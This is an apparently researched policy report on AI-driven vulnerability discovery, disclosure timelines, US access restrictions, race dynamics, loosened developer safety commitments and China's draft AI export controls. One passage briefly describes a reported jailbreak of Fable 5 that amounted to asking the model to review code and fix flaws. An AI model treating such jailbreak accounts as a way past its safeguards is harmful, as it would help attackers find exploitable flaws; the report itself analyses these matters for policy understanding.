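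In May, Anthropic gave three explanations. Maintainers had had little time, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were already overloaded. The first explanation was much weaker by November. The third is convincing, because several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A fourth possible explanation, based on the November figures, is that some reports were wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that these may include false positives. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but nobody knows whether the unreviewed ones are as reliable.

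Between 22 May and 2 November, the backlog of reported flaws without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over that period, and maintainers patched about three. At three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws. This estimate is rough, partly because the company removed many duplicates from its totals in November, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

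In June, Anthropic and about 20 other organisations launched Akrites, a shared team that helps maintainers of critical open-source projects handle vulnerability reports, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The eight founding members that *Policy Pulse* names are all American companies.

### What others running the same code learned, and when

Anthropic's policy in 2026 was to publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovering it, or around 45 days after a patch if one arrived sooner. In May, severe flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. At that pace, if Mythos Preview found a severe flaw in a free software library and Anthropic told the maintainer the same day, Anthropic would publish the details about two months after the discovery.

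| Who runs the library | If the maintainer patches it in two weeks | If nobody patches it |
|---|---|---|
| A Glasswing partner that scans it with the model | Whenever its own scan finds the flaw | Whenever its own scan finds the flaw |
| The maintainer | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Any other user, in China or elsewhere | Patch on day 14, details around day 59 | Details on day 90, without a patch |

A Chinese bank that uses an open-source library gets the patch at the same time as a Brazilian bank or a small American one. For open-source software, the main divide is between Glasswing members and everyone else, and most non-members are not Chinese. China is at a greater disadvantage with its closed software. Anthropic's policy covers closed products only if the company is authorised to examine them, so a Chinese maker outside the programme would hear nothing about flaws in its products.

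Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but it lets anyone check, once the report is published, that Anthropic has not altered it. Anthropic adds the severity after telling the maintainer, and names the affected project only when the disclosure deadline passes. Until then, a foreign government can count the severe flaws but cannot tell which of its hospitals they affect.

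Many of these flaws must have passed the deadline without a patch. Anthropic had reported 1,596 by 22 May, so the 90-day deadline for all of them had passed by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches made by November were for this early group, 967 flaws would have remained unpatched, minus any that Anthropic later withdrew or counted as duplicates. For each one, the company had to extend the deadline or publish a flaw that users could not yet fix.

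Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadlines for reports made from 1 January 2027. The target will be 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, with a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Organisations outside the programme will learn about flaws sooner, but so will attackers, and overloaded maintainers will have less time to write a patch.

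A patch protects only those who install it, and *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can use the patch to find the flaw it repairs. Operators who update slowly are therefore at greater risk for a while after a patch comes out, and AI can add to that risk by helping attackers work out the flaw faster.

### Washington suspends foreign access

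In June the US government briefly cut off foreign users, including those in allied countries, from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was only modestly better on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards against cyber misuse.

On 12 June, the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5, the government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's foreign members could keep using it.

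Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, already public vulnerabilities, and said that other available models could find them without a jailbreak. This account comes from a company that was losing customers, and officials may have known more than they told it. But because they published no evidence, foreign governments could not tell whether the order responded to a serious danger.

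The Commerce Department partly cleared Mythos 5 in late June, while Fable 5 remained offline. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials, and that the two sides were working on a policy for future cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

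The order shows that a foreign defender's access to an American model can depend on the US government as well as the developer. A French or Japanese company could meet all of Anthropic's security requirements and still suddenly lose access. Anthropic said it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

### Reactions in China

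Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, warned that Mythos Preview posed risks to Chinese infrastructure. The concern is reasonable because the model had found flaws in every major operating system, and many Chinese networks run the same software as foreign ones. His ministry is an intelligence service, so it also has an interest in using vulnerabilities as weapons.

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, presented his company's AI system for finding vulnerabilities as a response to Mythos, though most of the 360 system's claimed findings were still unconfirmed in June.

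### Whether restricted access bought time to patch

Anthropic's case for restricting the model depends on how long its lead lasted and how much defenders fixed in that time. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months. For attacks on simulated networks, the lead was much shorter. By May, UK AISI had published that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that both averaged around 22 steps. Mythos Preview kept a longer lead at building exploits, though by August an open-weight Chinese model roughly matched it on one benchmark.

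Large companies fixed many vulnerabilities in the meantime. Mozilla fixed 271, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox. Palo Alto Networks put over five times its usual number of patches into one release. Epoch AI also found a spike in severe vulnerabilities published by 21 major technology organisations, as would be expected if they were finding and fixing more flaws. Other AI models could have contributed to the spike.

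It is less clear that the companies needed Mythos Preview for this. In three weeks, businesses used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. That is over three times the number open-source maintainers had patched by November in response to all of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic explains that a company can fix its own code quickly, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. The number of available engineers may therefore matter more than access to the strongest model.

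The delay was probably still worthwhile. If Anthropic had released the model in April without adequate safeguards, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws while over 99% of them were unpatched. Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 was released with similar abilities on many tests and no disaster followed. That is some evidence that Anthropic overstated the danger, but GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards and was weaker at building exploits. No one can observe how many attacks an open release of Mythos Preview would have caused.

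### Whether exclusion encourages others to build their own

Zhou's statements are the most direct evidence that leaving China out of Glasswing gave Chinese companies a reason to build a rival system. But he was also selling security products, and a threat from Mythos would help sell them.

China also had reasons to build such systems before April. Zhou called vulnerabilities strategic resources in 2017, and since 2021 Chinese rules have required that flaws be reported to the state. Chinese developers also want better coding models for commercial reasons, and according to Anthropic, those models will get better at hacking too. Access to Glasswing would have removed at most one of several motives. The June suspension may have given allied countries a similar motive, since their companies had less reason before then to doubt their access to American models.

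The evidence that excluded organisations keep their findings secret is even weaker. 360 reported at least one flaw to Microsoft. But a state keeping flaws secret would leave few public signs, so the lack of evidence doesn't settle the question.

Other people sometimes find the same flaws, so anyone keeping a flaw secret can rely on it less. VulnCheck identified several flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. One was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where a company called AISLE had discovered the flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report. But by November most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched, so anyone who had found them independently could keep exploiting them.

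## Rivals outside the rules and the weakening of developers' own commitments

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it could not keep a model's risks acceptable. The companies' stated reasons concern competition in general, and their closest competitors are American, so it is unclear whether Chinese rivals caused these changes. If they did, a lack of rules in China would have weakened safety in the United States.

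### Why a race can reduce safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Their model has three main variables:

- Capability (x) is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
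- Safety (s) is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest x − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing. Its own success is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e. With e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start at full safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%, but a tenth of its wins now end in disaster. That cancels the gain, so neither team cuts its safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

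If each team learns only its own capability, weak teams have a reason to take fewer precautions. Each team's best choice is to set its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sets its safety level equal to the gap between the two capabilities, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would let the weaker team win by dropping its own precautions.

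| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

In this example, knowing how close a rival is increases the danger on average. The knowledge removes the danger when the rival is far behind, but this is outweighed by how much worse it makes the danger when the rival is close. The result can reverse when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill.

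The number of teams and their enmity often matter more than what they know. With µ still at 2, the paper's formulas give these risks:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model, so that the better performer doesn't always win. For two states, the chance that one of them wins is

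1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where d is its lead in performance (capability minus safety) and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m is 1, and 95% of the time if m is 6.

In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public raises the risk only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge makes the race safer. At these lower values, cutting corners adds too little to a state's chance of winning, and a state that knows it is far ahead or behind has even less reason to do it.

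They illustrate the argument with earlier races. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But the Soviet Union's open launch of Sputnik in 1957, only four months before the first American satellite, made the United States speed up. South Africa's secret nuclear programme, by contrast, did not set off a race with its rivals. The researchers chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases show that the model is plausible but do not test it.

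For AI, this suggests that disclosing capabilities helps when rivals overestimate each other, or when a small lead brings little advantage. It may hurt when two developers are nearly level and both think that coming first is worth almost any risk. The measured gap of several months between Chinese and American models could fit either case, because nobody knows how much advantage such a lead brings. Companies that come second can still sell their models, so coming first matters less in the commercial race than in the theoretical models, where there is a single prize. Governments may think it matters more in the military race.

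In AI, the developer that loses the race can also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides' precautions affect the risk, each side takes fewer, because its precautions slow only itself but reduce the risk for both. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, safety falls by up to 45%.

Both models deal with information about capabilities, not safeguards. Publishing safety measures could help even where publishing capabilities would do harm, because a developer that learns its rival is testing carefully might feel less pressure to hurry. The companies' own policies depend on both kinds of information.

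### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI has to meet four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the release happened.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
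- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has published an open-weight model. Users can remove that model's refusals, so OpenAI could be more protective than the rival even with quite weak safeguards. The stronger constraint is the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. OpenAI could argue that attackers who can already download a capable model gain little from a second one. But a hosted model that is easier to use, or slightly better at building exploits, could help people who would never have run the downloaded one.

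OpenAI can use the clause against Chinese developers that don't disclose their test results, because it can download an open-weight model and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The capabilities and safeguards of an American competitor's closed model would be harder to confirm, since only that company can fully examine it.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. An internal group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it may redact them to protect safety or intellectual property.

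OpenAI now has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it. This limits the competitor clause, because OpenAI can loosen a voluntary standard when a rival misbehaves but can't cancel a legal duty that way.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in 2023, included a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, a footnote in that first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to cases where another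 developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would have pressed the US government to regulate.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the pledge. The company argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It turned its more demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, into recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not commit to following them alone.

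Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do. Two of these promises concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay if necessary until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
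| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

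Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, even though this is when the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause, but the policy doesn't require it to. Version 3.4, from July, still has an appendix on competitors.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change and named no Chinese company in any of them. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth and away from regulation. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND judged that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security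 agencies. The first and third problems would have remained even without competitors.

Anthropic put more emphasis on competition when it spoke to the press. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

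Critics object that the old promise had looked firmer than it was. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken them. That would be a race to the bottom among the companies that do publish frameworks.

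They nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably, partly because the old one had discouraged honesty. If Anthropic declared that a model had passed a high threshold, it might have had to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had a reason not to say so. Under the new policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic can now say that the danger is unacceptably high without having to stop. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risk, but this is less likely to change what the company does. Anthropic largely writes the reports itself, and outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

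Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had. Six weeks later, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public over concerns about cyberattacks, which no pledge had required it to do. Cyberattack had never been a formal category in the old policy, and the February rewrite removed all references to it. The written policy is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic does, which may be more or less cautious than the policy suggests. But a company that withholds a model by choice can later release it without breaking a promise.

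### Distillation and technical secrecy

American developers accuse Chinese companies of training models on the answers of American models without permission, a practice called distillation. Distillation adds to the pressure of a race because copying a lead costs less than building one. This reduces the value of being first and of spending money on a careful release.

The complaint is plausible, because better defences against distillation have reportedly helped delay the next Chinese models, which suggests that copying helped with earlier ones. But the delay doesn't show how much copying contributed to any particular model, or whether a company broke the terms of use. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller ones, so the method itself is not evidence of wrongdoing.

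Chinese state media have questioned the purpose of American restrictions in general. In an editorial about Anthropic's call for a slowdown, Global Times accused the company of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers". That may be a fair criticism of how a restriction affects competition, but it doesn't settle whether a given company copied a model.

A developer worried about copying has good reason to hide some information. It may keep its training methods secret, or show users only a summary of a model's reasoning because the full version makes better training material. It may also block accounts that send unusually many questions, which could hinder independent testers who work at scale. Anthropic redacts details of its training methods from its Risk Reports, and OpenAI may redact its safety results to protect intellectual property. Both companies would have commercial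 reasons to do this even if every competitor were American.

The risk of distillation is a weak reason to withhold most information about a model's capabilities. A competitor can't train a model on another model's score of 57% on a test, or on the number of zero-days that model found. A developer could publish those results and still keep its training methods and the model's reasoning secret.

Distillation has not always led developers to make stricter commitments. In October 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation from the security standard for its less capable models. It said those models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds, though distillation remained a concern for stronger ones.

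### Pacing and the lead over China

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies should slow down, but by no more than their lead over China allowed. If American companies slowed further, he wrote, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", to leave more room for caution.

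If American developers are six months ahead of Chinese developers, they could stop completely for six months, or work at four-fifths of their normal speed for two and a half years, before the Chinese caught up. This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, by distillation or by studying published methods, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer. Extensive distillation would therefore weaken the argument that China would race past if American developers slowed down.

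Under Amodei's proposal, safety advocates would have to support tighter export controls and faster American research to gain time for caution, even though both could increase Chinese distrust. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity makes both sides less careful. A longer lead might still be worth the added distrust, since a wide gap reduces the risk when both sides know about it.

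*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of competition between great powers, gives Amodei some support. In the model, a lagging side that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Chinese AI companies do not fit this pattern well, since they have published the weights of capable AI models with few safety results while still behind. But the paper concerns technologies that create large shared risks, and the companies may not have thought that their releases created such risks.

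Chinese officials and newspapers rejected the call for pacing within days. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily called the American executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. The newspaper also said a global safety framework without China would not be global. Global Times called the idea a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman warned against fearmongering and confrontation.

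The Chinese critics are right that the plan serves American interests, since under it China would accept permanent second place while its competitors decide how fast to go. The same executives would also profit from tighter limits on Chinese companies. But this doesn't show that the danger is invented, and Chinese regulators are also planning for loss of control. In May they issued rules requiring developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents, and they have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and prioritise them.

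Whether China would slow down in return is much less clear. Beijing can delay releases, as it did with chatbots in 2023, but those delays applied to services offered to the public, not to the training of stronger models. Since early 2026 the government has also been pushing to bring AI into every industry. Amodei's assumption that Chinese projects would not pace themselves is reasonable, though American companies have given Beijing little reason to slow down.

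Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts that any lead would satisfy Washington. She writes in ChinaTalk that she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. She argues that the worry about China is more psychological than technical, because it has continued for a year even though Chinese models consistently trailed in evaluations.

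She thinks people keep worrying because they look past the capability gap to other Chinese strengths, which they then overestimate:

- Talent: several well-known researchers have moved back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- Electricity: China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn that power into AI computing.
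- Data: Chinese and American developers train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training, which need specialised data that surveillance records don't provide.

If every Chinese strength counts as a reason to go faster, she warns, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

Her account also exposes a limit of the race models, in which rivals believe the information they receive. Publishing evidence of a wide gap should calm a race, but it can't if the leader suspects that its rival has a hidden advantage. More Chinese disclosure might not help much, since American officials could dismiss low scores as incomplete and treat high ones as proof of a threat.

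The worry is partly psychological, but UK AISI's cyber tests also give it some support, since they suggest that open-weight models are catching up with the best closed ones. An official could accept every benchmark and still reasonably fear that the lead will be gone before a slowdown ends. Qian's criticism is strongest against people who refuse to say how large a lead would be enough. They could answer it by stating in advance how long a delay a given measured gap would justify.

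### Chinese rivals or American ones

The timing suggests that competition from China was not the main cause of the weaker commitments. Anthropic already had an exception to its commitments in 2023 in case rivals acted recklessly, and it broadened that exception in October 2024, before DeepSeek's success alarmed Washington in early 2025. OpenAI added its own clause about rivals roughly three months later, so DeepSeek may have influenced it, but the company mentioned only a growing number of developers with frontier models.

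The competitors closest to Anthropic are also American. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on one cyber test within weeks, while Chinese open-weight models took months to approach it on any cyber test. Some American developers are also careless, since xAI received the same failing grade as DeepSeek in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. Even if every Chinese company had published full test results in February 2026, Anthropic would still have had ambiguous tests, a government reluctant to regulate and American rivals free to continue.

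China may have had more influence indirectly, through American politics. Anthropic blamed the lack of federal action partly on a political shift towards competitiveness, and Qian describes how opponents of regulation use Chinese progress to argue against new rules. Fear of China may have helped prevent a federal law that would have bound Anthropic's American competitors. However, Anthropic did not make this connection, and lobbying by companies or dislike of regulation could have had the same effect without any Chinese rival.

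Williams and Freund conclude from Anthropic's own reasoning that if one company can't be careful alone, it should push harder for rules that bind all companies. A federal law could bind American developers without China's agreement, and would remove the pressure they face from their closest rivals. They could then all wait, but only for as long as their lead over China lasted.

Disclosure by Chinese developers would matter more if one of them came close to building a highly capable model. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if there is strong evidence about *all* of them, so a single company that published nothing could release Anthropic from the promise, even if that company had tested its model thoroughly.

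## China's draft export controls on AI models and the Manus case

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring developers to get a licence before sending the core technology of the most capable Chinese AI models abroad. The draft, Announcement 48, could also apply when a Chinese start-up moves its technology to a foreign company. Manus, a developer of AI agents, had already moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta, but Beijing had reversed the sale. The controls would give the Chinese government a record of what leaves the country, but they wouldn't require anyone to tell another government what a model can do.

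### What the draft covers

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk, recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where other countries depend on Chinese production. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

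Announcement 48 would add 40 entries, 23 of which concern AI. The table lists the entries most relevant to dangerous capabilities, as summarised in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Technology | Treatment | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology of large models | Licence | At least 10^26 FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a "global leading" level |
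| AI that generates and alters malicious code | Ban | Meets technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Licence | Meets set benchmarks |
| Models trained on "core data" | Ban | The developer provides the model as a service |
| Models trained on "important data" | Licence | As above, with some exclusions |
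| High-performance agents for sensitive systems | Ban | Used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government |
| Agents that plan, use tools or work together | Licence | Meets technical thresholds |

A model's core technology includes its weights, source code, architecture, and methods for training it or making it run faster. A model needs to meet only one of the three conditions.

The cyber entries treat attack tools more strictly than tools for finding flaws, which defenders also use. The security company 360 would need a licence to send its vulnerability-finding technology abroad if the technology met the benchmarks. China's 2021 rules already bar researchers from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker, so the state would control both the flaws and the tools that find them.

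It is less clear how the cyber entries apply to a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3, which can build exploits but also has many other uses. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, suggests that the answer may depend on whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for a sensitive setting. If so, the ban on malicious-code technology could cover a tool built for attacks but not a more capable general-purpose model.

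None of the AI entries in Akin's list covers a model's ability to help make biological weapons or to escape its operators' control. The draft's biomedical section bans the export of techniques for giving pathogens new properties, but these are laboratory methods.

The data entries could restrict a model even if its training data never left China. The Straits Times describes important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Core data is a more sensitive class. A company that trained a model on important data would need a licence to give a foreign customer the weights, unless it qualified for one of two exclusions:

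- Important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, did not substantially improve research on core technologies in its field, and does not reappear in the model's output. The company must also have taken the necessary security measures.
- The important data was lawfully available to the public.

For a model trained on 20 trillion words, 0.1% would be 20 billion words. A developer would need good records to show that it was below that limit. Even then, its model could need a licence for another reason, such as having more than 2 trillion parameters.

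### Which Chinese models meet the thresholds

ChinaTalk checked the thresholds against Epoch AI's data on 20 October.

| Condition | Chinese models that met it |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP | No released model |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| "Global leading" level | Depends on the ranking |

The compute threshold in the first condition matches California's, and the largest Chinese models had used about a fifth of that amount. The parameter threshold will probably cover many more models soon. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan all had models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion. A developer could still avoid the threshold by designing a model slightly below it.

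"Global leading" means that a model ranks among the world's top ten when its developer exports it. The draft refers to public evaluations by leading testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but doesn't name any. It allows several kinds of ranking, including overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. GLM-5.3 has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, but its strong result on ExploitBench might have put it in the top ten for a specialised ability. A cheap model with no unusual abilities could also qualify if enough people use it.

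This condition could give developers a reason to disclose less. A company that publishes excellent results, even for safety, helps show that its model needs a licence. The effect is likely to be small if licences are quick and easy to get.

### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

Publishing the weights of a new model above one of the thresholds appears to count as an export under the draft. The ministry's spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology moved from inside China to outside, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). But the ministry plans to give open-source releases automatic licences, so a company could generally publish once it had reported the release. Weights that are already public, such as Kimi K3's, would be exempt.

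| How a foreign user gets the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Not an export of the model |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Exempt |
| By downloading newly published weights | Export with an automatic licence |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
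| By receiving weights privately and running them abroad | Export that normally needs a licence |

A company that privately gave its model weights to one German bank would normally need a full licence, but it could publish the same weights for anyone, including criminals, to download under an automatic licence. This is odd if the rule's main aim is to prevent misuse. The rule makes more sense as a way to control commercial transfers without hurting China's open-weight developers. ChinaTalk also interprets the entry on large models as mainly about protecting intellectual property.

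The ministry gives safety as one of its reasons. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's concern that non-state actors could use malicious-code technology against critical systems. This concern is a good reason for the cyber entries, but it does less to explain why the need for a licence should depend on a model's size.

The ministry had considered stricter controls. Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in July that officials had talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign downloads of model weights. The October draft is much more favourable to open weights. The ministry said it had listened to major companies before drafting it, so their objections may explain the change. But once releases need licences, officials could slow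 or refuse them by ending automatic approval.

### Registration before the catalogue is final

The comment period on the proposed licence rules ended on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have been published by the end of that month. Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) reports that the previous full revision took a year. The ministries published a draft in December 2022 and the final version, which took effect immediately, in December 2023. At that pace, the new AI entries would become final in the autumn of 2027.

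Companies already have to register exports of all 40 technologies, however. This duty began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It includes exports that companies had started but not finished. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company must register before it does any of the following:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad
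- lets someone abroad use technology from China, for example under a licence
- changes the owner or actual controller of technology in China to a foreign entity
- makes another kind of export that the ministry has told companies to register

The company reports the technology, its intended use, the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the deal. The ministry explained in answers republished by ITHome that the company must decide for itself whether the duty applies.

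ChinaTalk found no interim register like this in earlier revisions. It thinks Beijing is collecting data to help decide what to license. The register therefore makes companies disclose technology exports to the state before it has settled its rules.

At least two major developers have used the registration process. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This took no more than six days. None of DeepSeek's known models had reached 2 trillion parameters by 20 October, so it may have registered because it was releasing a larger one, because another entry applied, or as a precaution.

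ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the catalogue is final. Developers who rush might cut safety testing. Automatic licences would reduce the incentive to rush, but companies can't yet be sure of getting them.

### The Manus case

A Chinese team launched Manus, an AI agent, in March 2025 and later moved the company's registered headquarters to Singapore. In December Meta signed a deal to buy the company. ChinaTalk reports that China's Commerce Ministry reviewed the sale, and that a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, then caused its reversal.

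The most detailed account of the commission's reasons comes from Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), a news digest that is a much weaker source than an official decision. It gives three:

- The team had developed Manus's core technology in China.
- The product processed very large amounts of user data.
- The company had not completed the legal separation between its Singapore headquarters and two affiliated companies in Beijing.

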